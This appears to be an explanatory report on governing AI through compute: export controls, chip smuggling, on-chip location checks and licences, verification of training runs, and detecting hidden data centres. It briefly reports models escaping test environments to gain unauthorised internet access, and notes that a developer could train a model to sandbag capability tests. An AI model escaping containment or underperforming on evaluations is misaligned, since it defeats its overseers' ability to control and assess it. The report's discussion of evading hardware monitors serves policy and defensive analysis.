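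### Is the nuclear record a good model anyway?

A *Foreign Affairs* article of September 2026, which Minval carried in Russian, argues that admirers of the nuclear system overrate its success. There are only nine nuclear powers today, though President John F. Kennedy predicted in 1963 that there would be 15 to 25 within a decade. But South Korea and Taiwan gave up early programmes under intense American pressure, backed by security guarantees and threats to withdraw military support, and Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to build the bomb and succeeded.

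Most of this agrees with the evidence that politics did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. But the article overstates its case when it credits Israeli air strikes with destroying Iraq's nuclear programme, since Iraq began its secret centrifuge work six years after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. The South Korean and Taiwanese cases may even support the case for chip controls. The United States persuaded both governments because they depended on it for other things, and many countries now depend on American companies for chips, although such pressure works better on allies than on China.

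The article also stresses that private companies develop AI, and that no AI event comparable to Hiroshima has turned fear into political action. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* reports the same argument in Romanian. Recent incidents in which advanced models left their test environments and gained unauthorised internet access worried officials in Washington but caused no large-scale damage. According to the article, these incidents are therefore unlikely to sustain public pressure for strict oversight.

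Hatz offers the fullest reply to such criticism. Her review lists the differences between the two technologies but concludes that the comparison is useful despite them, and sometimes because of them. Researchers can borrow precise concepts from nuclear strategy, learn from failures, or take radical proposals more seriously because statesmen once did. She also cites a study by Mauricio Baker, who thinks verifying an AI agreement could become about as manageable as verifying past nuclear ones, provided governments focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance.

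Hatz makes a good case for studying nuclear history, but her argument is not evidence that chip controls work, because she also values learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The case for chip controls has to rest on what happened when a government used them.

### American export controls since 2022

The American rules rank chips by a score, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,840.

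From October 2022, exporters needed a licence to send China a chip that scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and had very fast links to other chips. Nvidia then made the H800, which was as fast at arithmetic as the H100 but needed no licence because its links were slower. Chinese companies bought it until October 2023, when the Commerce Department dropped the condition about links and added a limit on performance relative to the area of silicon.

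Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market. It scores 2,368, about 15 per cent of the H100's score, but its faster memory lets it read the 70-gigabyte model 57 times a second, compared with 48 for the H100. Buyers limited to the H20 therefore lost a great deal if they wanted to train a large model, but little if they wanted to run one for a few users at a time.

| Nvidia chip | Score | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | American rule for sales to China |
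|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2.0 | Licence required from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,840 | 3.35 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | Legal until April 2025, then under licence |
| H200 | 15,840 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8.0 | Too powerful for the January 2026 relaxation |

The controls spread to other parts of the supply chain. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. In January 2025 President Joe Biden's administration published a worldwide scheme, often called the AI diffusion rule, which gave 18 close allies nearly unrestricted access to chips and capped sales to most other countries. It also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. President Donald Trump's administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the scheme, two days before companies had to start complying.

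Trump's policy on chip sales to China changed several times. His administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, then promised in July to license them. The commerce secretary linked this reversal to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200, for a 25 per cent share.

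The resulting rule, published in January 2026, let officials consider licences case by case for chips that scored below 21,000 and had a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes per second. The new score ceiling was more than four times the original limit of 4,800. Sellers had to have the chips independently tested in the United States. For each product, they could ship China no more than half the computing power they had sold to American customers.

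Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing such limits at least once a year, because a chip that is exceptional today may soon be ordinary. The changes of 2025 are hard to explain in that way, because the American government was using access to chips to bargain over trade. The IAEA does not change the significant quantity of plutonium for that purpose. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the research institute Chatham House, argues that controls on chips and other hardware will not by themselves stop China from developing advanced AI.

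In March 2026, news organisations reported a draft rule that would have extended American control well beyond China by requiring exporters to get approval to send AI chips to almost any country. Small orders would have had a simple review, while an installation of 200,000 chips or more would have required commitments from the buyer's government, possibly including investment in American data centres. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft later that month. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export control bills. Congress was also considering the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to check that chips remain in authorised places.

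An American licence also does not guarantee a sale. In 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible hidden controls in its H20 chip and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Nvidia denied that the chip had such controls.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The researchers had no shipping records, so they relied largely on public reports of smuggling networks and their sales. This method misses undiscovered networks and can count the same chips twice if two reports describe different stages of one deal.

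The uncertainty is large enough to matter. If every smuggled chip performed like an H100 and ran at 30 per cent of its peak speed, 140,000 of them could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 28 days. With 10,000 chips, it would take more than a year. (Buyers scattered across many companies could not easily combine their chips, so even the higher number might not produce one such model.)

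The *Financial Times* used sales contracts, company filings and people in the trade to estimate that at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the United States blocked the H20. At about $50,000 a chip, that would be roughly 20,000 chips. These records are better evidence for the deals they cover, but they give only a minimum for the total.

Official sales figures can also mislead. Singapore accounted for about 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year but less than 2 per cent of its shipments, because many companies buy through offices there. Treating the whole difference as smuggling would greatly overstate the problem, though some chips do leave their first delivery address.

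Court cases show how chip smuggling works. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, some relabelled with a fake company's name. In March 2026 they charged three people linked to the server manufacturer Super Micro with diverting servers to China. They allege that the group showed inspectors dummy servers after the real ones were gone. IAEA inspectors also have to watch for dummy fuel assemblies, but they can test whether fuel is real by measuring its radiation.

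The United States has not tried to track chips with anything like the IAEA's system for fissile material. In 2025 it had a single export control officer covering Southeast Asia and Australia. The high smuggling estimates are therefore better evidence of what happens under weak enforcement than of what a well-funded chip registry could achieve. They do show that a concentrated supply chain is not enough to control chips. The manufacturer knows how many chips it made, but controlling them also requires knowing where they went.

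Chinese companies can rent chips in foreign data centres instead of importing them. The export rules on the hardware mostly did not prevent this. But access to a rented chip is easier to end than access to a smuggled one, because the data centre's owner can cut off the customer.

### Did the controls slow Chinese developers?

American firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10 per cent, according to an estimate in Foreign Affairs. The article describes this lead as the main American advantage, more important than the quality of the models. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, had little reason to overstate the effect of American policy, but he said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

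The controls caused only part of the gap, since American companies were also spending much more on data centres. China's government reduced its companies' supply further by discouraging them from buying the chips that the United States allowed.

The effect on the best Chinese models is harder to see. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the original rule. The final training run used 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on that cluster. V3 is clear evidence that the early rule left enough hardware for a strong model, but weaker evidence about the later rules, because companies were still using chips they had bought before the loophole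 closed.

Nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have done with unlimited chips. They might have caught up completely, or they might have put less effort into efficiency. Having fewer chips most likely limits their scale, because a company can still train one good model but has less capacity for running experiments and serving customers. That would explain why the best models are only months apart despite a sevenfold difference in hardware.

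Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute controls may determine when an actor gets a capability, not whether it does. The delay is useful if somebody uses it, for instance to build defences. A delay of several months would be much less than non-proliferation policy usually aims for, and better algorithms may shorten it further.

### What the controls cost

Sastry and colleagues call denying compute "a blunt instrument". It stops a hospital's project as effectively as a weapons laboratory's, and they want governments to use it only against harms so large that nobody could pay for the damage afterwards. They would exempt consumer hardware. Under their assumptions about price and efficiency, renting enough H100s for 10^26 operations would cost about $520 million, so a threshold at that level would not affect individuals, universities or small companies.

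Export controls on AI chips sometimes cover consumer hardware too. The American rule of October 2023 covered the GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, and Nvidia made a slower version for China. The overlap between consumer and AI hardware could grow if developers learn to train large models across many ordinary graphics cards. Governments would then have to monitor far more people or accept that the controls no longer cover the danger.

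Controls also encourage the target country to build its own supply chain. A Chinese company that cannot rely on Nvidia has a strong reason to buy from Huawei, which can use the revenue to improve its chips. If China eventually makes competitive chips in large numbers, the United States will lose both the sales and the ability to deny China chips. Supporters of selling chips such as the H200 hope that sales will keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

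But China wanted self-sufficiency long before 2022. It made advanced chips a priority in its "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015, and Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H20 suggests that American sales would not have ended the effort. Controls on finished chips encourage China to develop replacements, while controls on lithography machines and memory slow that work. Using both kinds of control looks more defensible than restricting finished chips alone, though it also has drawbacks. In October 2025 China announced strict export controls on rare earths, which many manufacturers of advanced equipment need, and showed that it too can restrict critical supplies.

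Every limit on who may own chips gives more power to whoever sets the limit and to those who already have chips. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of leading AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. She finds the analogy helpful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. Export controls do not change these executives' position, because the controls restrict foreign buyers and not what American companies may train. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first.

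Other countries have reason to worry about depending on a few American suppliers. The abandoned diffusion rule would have capped chip sales to many of them, including Poland, Switzerland and India. Haydn Belfield, one of Sastry's main co-authors, has proposed an agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only states with adequate domestic regulation could have powerful chips. Somebody would have to judge which regulation was adequate, and an excluded government might suspect the judge of trying to keep its own lead in AI.

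In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded later, once the superpowers could destroy each other and saw a common interest in limiting the spread of the bomb. It also offered other states peaceful nuclear technology in return for inspections. The "Chips for Peace" proposal, by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, would offer a similar exchange. Members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to states that stayed out.

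Legal safeguards could reduce the risk of abuse within a country. Sastry and colleagues recommend judicial review, public reports, whistle-blower protection and limits on what regulators may demand. These would do little to protect a foreign buyer if Washington decided to stop a shipment.

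## Can the control be built into the chip, and can hidden chips be found?

An export licence governs the sale of a chip, but smugglers move chips afterwards. Engineers have therefore proposed building controls into the chip that would report its location, stop it running without permission or restrict how it works with other chips. Most of these controls were still designs in December 2026. Location reporting was the most developed, partly because it requires the fewest changes to the hardware.

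### Checking location by signal delay

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. A trusted computer at a known address, called a *landmark server*, can use this to work out how far away a chip could be. The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. If the round trip takes time *t* and the signal travels at speed *v*:

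distance to the chip ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Suppose a company has declared that its chips are in Kuala Lumpur. A landmark server in the city gets a reply from one of them after 10 milliseconds, so that chip is within about 1,000 kilometres, or 1,500 even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. The chip therefore can't be in China, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 kilometres away.

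A quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, while a slow one is inconclusive because the network may be congested. Smugglers can't speed up a reply, so if they used a computer in Kuala Lumpur to pass the question on to a chip in Shenzhen, the extra distance would show in the timing. But if they extracted the chip's secret key and put it in the Kuala Lumpur computer, that computer could answer on time without the chip. The method therefore assumes that nobody can extract the key, even with the chip in a laboratory.

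Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that modern GPUs can already prove their identity and that the check has worked in a demonstration on H100s. Nvidia also sells a related product, Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia, a program that the customer installs on each server sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to the company's cloud service. Chips of the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations also sign a record of their firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs them), so that Nvidia can confirm they are genuine and unaltered. This firmware check doesn't work on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200 chips in the smuggling case that American prosecutors described in December 2025.

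Nvidia first presented the service as optional. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. These firms would use it to show American auditors which chips they have and where. At the time, the service covered just over 100,000 GPUs, or about one for every 200 of the world's advanced AI chips from all makers.

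TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how audits would establish location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes a mixture of server data and signal delay. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed a penalty for customers who don't comply. Operators can presumably remove the software from a server, or never install it on servers they want to hide. It is therefore better at helping honest customers show that they comply than at tracking stolen chips, though a gap in the records would give an auditor somewhere to start.

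Knowing a chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. A Chinese company can rent a chip that never leaves Malaysia.

### Licences that expire

A location check can raise an alarm, but someone still has to recover the chip. Recovery would matter less if the chip needed an unexpired licence to run. The licence would be a short file that names the chip and carries the regulator's digital signature. The chip's firmware would check the signature and stop the chip when the licence ran out. *How to Catch a GPU* cites James Petrie's 2024 design for *offline* licensing, in which the chip needs no permanent internet connection. An owner could bring each new licence to the data centre on a memory stick.

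The chip has to measure time or usage in a way that its owner can't reset. If it relied on the server's clock, the owner could turn the clock back. A counter of completed operations avoids that problem, but it must survive power cuts and attempts to rewrite it. The owner must also be unable to replace the firmware with an older version that doesn't check for a licence. And the regulator has to protect its signing key, because anyone who stole it could license every smuggled chip.

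For AI chips, a built-in lock remains a proposal. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that he wanted American rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He also said that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. But tracking a chip is easier than building a lock that its owner cannot bypass.

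### Limits on linking chips

Developers split the training of a large model among thousands of chips. Each chip processes some of the data and calculates how the weights should change. The chips combine their results before the next step. A control could allow fast links within a small group of chips and only slow links outside it. Small groups could still run finished models for customers, but chips training a model in a large group would spend most of their time waiting for data.

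Training a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each moves at least 200 gigabytes in every full exchange between chips. With one exchange per step, the exchanges for 100,000 training steps would take about 11 hours over links of 500 gigabytes a second, but 231 days at one gigabyte a second. If the developer redesigned the training so that the chips exchanged results only once every 100 steps, the 231 days would fall to a little over two. Such methods already exist, with some loss of quality or efficiency, and *How to Catch a GPU* lists low-bandwidth training among the trends that make compute limits harder to maintain.

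The H800, which had slower links to other chips, came closest to a real test, but DeepSeek was able to train V3 on it. Those links were still fast, and nothing limited how many chips a buyer could connect, so the case shows only that a mild restriction failed. Under a strict limit, each chip would have to recognise the others in its group and block fast traffic from any chip outside it. The limit would work only if the owner couldn't add another route for the data or disguise an outside chip as a member.

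### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general device. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a smaller chip called the *guarantee processor*. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could encrypt it, record facts about the computation and, if the owner or regulators chose, enforce rules.

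The main attraction is privacy. Suppose two governments agree to train no model with more than a certain number of operations, but neither wants to show the other its code. The guarantee processors in a data centre could count the operations on their own chips, combine the totals and produce a signed statement that the run stayed below the limit, without revealing the exact figure. The same hardware could check a chip's location, require a licence for large jobs, or encrypt a model's weights so that they work only on approved chips.

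The chip's owner might set and change the rules alone, or a change might need the approval of several states. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor could block the AI chip unless someone regularly installed a firmware update, for example every three months.

The enclosure would have to detect attempts to open it and wipe the secret keys in response. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The designers want this response to be completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. They would publish the whole design, and all parties would need to monitor the factories, since a government has no reason to trust an enclosure that its rival built in private.

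Locks on nuclear warheads must resist intruders, but soldiers also guard the warheads. An AI chip might spend years in the hands of the government it is meant to restrict, whose engineers could buy spare chips to practise on. Petrie and colleagues therefore ask for protection against "highly-motivated nation states". They are confident that some version is feasible, but accept that early versions may have weaker security and simpler rules. Testing a model's abilities inside the device is especially uncertain, because a developer could train the model to do badly on the test.

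Some of the parts needed to build the control into a chip exist. Companies sell chips with *confidential computing*, which encrypts data while the chip works on it and can prove which software is running. But nobody has yet combined these parts into a device that a hostile state can't open.

| Mechanism | Status in December 2026 | What it assumes about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Location by signal delay | Demonstrated on H100s; Nvidia's monitoring software in use on over 100,000 GPUs | Nobody can extract a chip's secret key |
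| Expiring licence | Proposal for AI chips | The owner can't reset the counter, forge a licence or replace the firmware |
| Limit on linking chips | Slower links sold in the H800; a fixed limit on group size is a proposal | The owner can't add links or disguise an outside chip |
| Flexible guarantees | Proposal, with some components on sale | The enclosure resists a state's own laboratories |

### Nvidia's objections and the Chip Security Act

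Nvidia opposed built-in switches in August 2025, saying its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). This is a serious objection to expiring licences, because a flaw in the licensing system could stop a very large number of chips at once, including those in hospitals and banks. It is much weaker against a delay check, which only requires the chip to respond to a query and can't turn anything off.

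Nvidia also has a commercial reason to worry about built-in controls. Chinese regulators questioned it about hidden controls in the H20 despite its denials, and other foreign customers might be equally suspicious of any American control in a chip. The Clipper chip failed partly because buyers could use encryption software without a government key. Buyers of AI chips have fewer alternatives, though Huawei wants to provide one.

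Trade associations for the technology and semiconductor industries objected on different grounds, calling location checks untested and asking for years of further review, including validation "at a global deployment scale". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, replied that Nvidia had already described software checks as technically feasible. The Fund called the demand for global validation a Catch-22, since nobody can test a system worldwide without deploying it.

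The campaigners seem right that tracking is feasible, particularly now that Nvidia requires some customers to use such software. The associations still have a point about scale. If one per cent of a million tracked chips failed a monthly check because of faults or slow networks, officials would have 10,000 cases a month to explain.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of representatives, including Foster, introduced a matching bill in the House. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad or to monitor the stock of them. Chipmakers would have to tell the government if they had credible information that chips had reached prohibited users. According to the Action Fund, the bill does not specify a technology and would allow periodic on-site audits, which suit data centres with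 no internet connection.

The bill is much milder than Foster's original plan. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft excluded consumer hardware and banned any feature that would weaken a chip's security or disable the chip without due process. Stronger measures, such as slowing chips down, would have to wait for a feasibility study. Nvidia's warning about kill switches therefore applies to little of what the bill would require in the near term.

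The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act, and by November 2026 the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to put the Act in the defence bill's final text, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, but Congress has done so every year for half a century, so the Act was likely to become law.

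The same package included the AI Overwatch Act, which had provisions against Chinese firms remotely using advanced chips in other countries. Eastland reports that a Commerce Department rule of November 2026 was already a first step towards blocking Chinese access to clusters large enough for advanced training.

### What an international agreement would have to check

American location rules are meant to keep chips out of China, but an agreement that included China would require checking what everyone's chips were doing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out one of the strictest proposals for such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far beyond human ability would probably cause human extinction if built with current methods.

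Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models. The coalition would also ban research into better algorithms that might lead to superintelligence, find existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use.

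The 10^24 limit is low. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much compute, and training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about five times. Scher and colleagues chose the limit because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms keep raising what a given amount of compute can achieve. They admit that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it does not exist.

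### Evidence inside a data centre

The IAEA's environmental samples can reveal enrichment long after it happened, but a swipe sample from a data centre would not show what its chips had computed. Training and running a model use the same kind of arithmetic, and the electricity ends up as heat in either case. New data overwrites old data in a chip's memory, and what remains disappears when the power goes off. The finished weights may be on a drive in another country. An inspector who arrives after a forbidden run therefore has almost nothing to examine unless someone recorded the run as it happened.

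One substitute is to make the developer keep records that inspectors can test. In a scheme the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, the developer saves copies of the model's weights at regular points during training and gives the inspector a *hash* of each, a short string of characters computed from the file. Changing a copy later would change its hash, so the inspector could detect it. The developer also declares the training data and code. The inspector then picks some stretches of training at random, uses the declared data and code to rerun each from the saved copy at its start, and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy, allowing for small rounding differences.

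Inspectors could repeat a random sample of stretches from the run instead of the whole run. If a fraction *f* of the stretches are false and inspectors test *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. With 5 per cent false and 60 tests, that is about 95 per cent. If the run had 10,000 stretches of equal length, the tests would use 0.6 per cent of the original compute. Inspectors need a computer that both sides trust and a way to protect the developer's secrets while the work runs on it.

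Re-running checks only the work that the operator declares. To find undeclared work, an inspector could draw up something like the IAEA's material balance:

unexplained work = what the chips could have done − declared work − allowance for idle time

Power and network meters would help show how chips are being used. A busy chip draws more electricity than an idle one. Chips training a model together exchange large amounts of data in a regular rhythm, while chips answering separate users need to exchange less. Inspectors could attach their own meters to the cables outside the servers, so they wouldn't have to trust the chips' maker. The readings would suggest what the chips are doing but not prove it, because some training methods have a model write millions of trial answers, which looks much like ordinary use, and an operator could add pointless traffic to disguise the pattern.

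The account would also have to be very precise. Assume that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. Ten thousand such chips perform about 10^25 operations in 30 days. If the operator reported 36 per cent instead of 40, the account would omit about 10^24 operations, which is Scher and colleagues' entire limit. Efficiency varies between jobs by more than those four percentage points. Inspectors at a plutonium plant face a similar difficulty, but they can weigh the material.

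### Three tasks for a verification system

Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory published *How to Catch a GPU* in July 2026. They divide verification into three problems: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, making sure new chips enter monitored sites, and finding existing chips outside those sites. They then ask how each problem becomes harder as a violation requires less compute.

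Koopmanschap and Barten think it is technically possible to stop violations at monitored sites. Inspectors, cameras, meters and re-running would all help, and if doubts remained, inspectors could have the whole site switched off. Checking that a building uses no electricity is much easier than checking what its chips are calculating. This fallback makes their conclusion credible but less impressive, because a country would be reluctant to join an agreement that might shut down its data centres whenever a meter gave an odd reading. They do not analyse legal, commercial or sovereignty obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

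They are similarly confident about new chips. A registry would track every AI chip from the factory through packaging to installation, and the coalition would halt production at any plant it couldn't monitor. This is plausible for now because so few companies supply advanced processors, memory and lithography machines. Small numbers of chips might still disappear in transit.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect verification to fail first at finding existing chips. They use data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. They think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

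Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't tell you where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the chips, or about three million. The catalogue was not meant to be complete, and an agreement would require owners to declare the rest. But a million missing chips would be enough for 100 secret sites of 10,000 chips each.

### How small can a hidden site be?

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but the chips fit in a building of around 2,000 square metres. Buildings that small rarely have such cooling equipment. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A satellite image can therefore reveal the site even if nobody has reported it.

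A building with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. An installation with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and uses ordinary air-conditioning units. It draws about 100 kilowatts, close to the 80 kilowatts of a small secret centrifuge plant.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its sample, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all those below. There were only four misses, so the true boundary could easily be somewhat higher or lower. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

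Electricity records have the same weakness, because cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories also have high demand day and night, as data centres do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some of which use as much as 500 megawatts. Inspectors would also need the electricity companies' cooperation, which a government hiding a site could refuse.

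All this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the chips. An owner who wanted to hide them could build underground or inside a factory that already used a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that nobody could completely rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. They describe this as the least certain part of their work. Whistle-blowers might matter more than satellites for finding these sites, but a small site has fewer staff who could report it.

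### How long would a hidden site need?

The time a training run takes is its total operations divided by the product of the number of chips, the maximum speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved in practice. If each chip has a maximum speed of 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of it, 10,000 chips complete 10^24 operations in 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days.

| Chips | What an observer might see if nobody hides it | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
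|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large data centre | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment on a modest building | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 | A container with air-conditioning units | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 16 | Two servers in a room | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |

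A site of 1,000 chips could exceed the limit in Scher and colleagues' agreement in a month while looking like part of a hospital. Satellites would probably find a site ten times larger, but it could exceed the limit in three days, before anyone had studied the images. Inspectors would therefore have to find hidden chips before the owner started using them. Several small sites could also share a training run if they used methods that need little communication between sites.

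*How to Catch a GPU* collects the limits from eight proposals, four of which don't specify numbers. The four that do are the proposal by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Banned above | Licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of an existing model | 10^22 FLOP; 16 H100s |
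| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP; 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP/s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP/s |

The limit of 16 H100s makes sense given Scher and colleagues' other figures. Sixteen chips would need five years to reach the banned level, but they could reach the monitored level of 10^22 operations in 18 days, and could carry out 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model in six months. Enforcing the limit would mean finding groups of chips small enough to fit in a cupboard, which no remote detection method can do.

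A ban on training above 10^27 FLOP is far easier to police than one above 10^24. *A Narrow Path* also proposes capping a cluster's speed at 10^19 FLOP/s, or 10,000 chips at full speed, which is about the size that satellites can reliably detect. A hidden site of that size would need eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. But a limit is only useful if models below it are safe, and the higher limit permits a thousand times as much training. Scher and colleagues prefer the lower one because they doubt that anyone can say how much training makes a model dangerous.

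Koopmanschap and Barten leave ordinary graphics cards out of their analysis, so their count of 20.2 million chips may understate what inspectors would have to find. They note that if a registry captured every new chip, inspectors would have to search only for those made before it began. A hidden stock would then shrink as its chips failed, because nobody could replace them. Without a registry, each year's production adds to the chips inspectors would have to look for when an agreement started.

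## How long does a dangerous AI capability need large amounts of hardware?

A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP prevents dangerous models only while they take more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation, so a fixed limit weakens over time. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job in this respect because physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb.

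In a chain reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which split other atoms. If the piece of uranium is too small, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. A bare sphere of weapon-grade uranium has to weigh about 50 kilograms to keep the reaction going. Designers can use much less by surrounding the metal with a material that reflects neutrons and squeezing it with explosives, but they still need more than a few grams. Centrifuges made enrichment cheaper and easier to hide, but they didn't remove the need for a minimum amount of uranium.

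Any AI capability presumably requires some minimum amount of computing too. Nobody knows what that minimum is, but developers keep achieving the same capabilities with less computing, which suggests that they are still well above it.

### Better algorithms

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. An investment *i* buys a number of operations, *f*ₕ(*i*), which depends on the price and speed of chips. Those operations then produce a level of performance *p*, which depends on the training method:

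*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Both functions improve over time. Training a program to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Researchers usually express progress in training methods as the factor by which the compute needed for a given result falls each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the main estimates for language models. An influential 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues was a factor of three per year, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker reached the same figure in 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) give higher estimates. The latter is by Aaron Scher, one of the researchers who proposed the 10^24 limit.

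| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Uncertainty | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3 times | 2 to 40 | Mostly pre-training |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 2 to 50 | Mostly pre-training |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 | All training |
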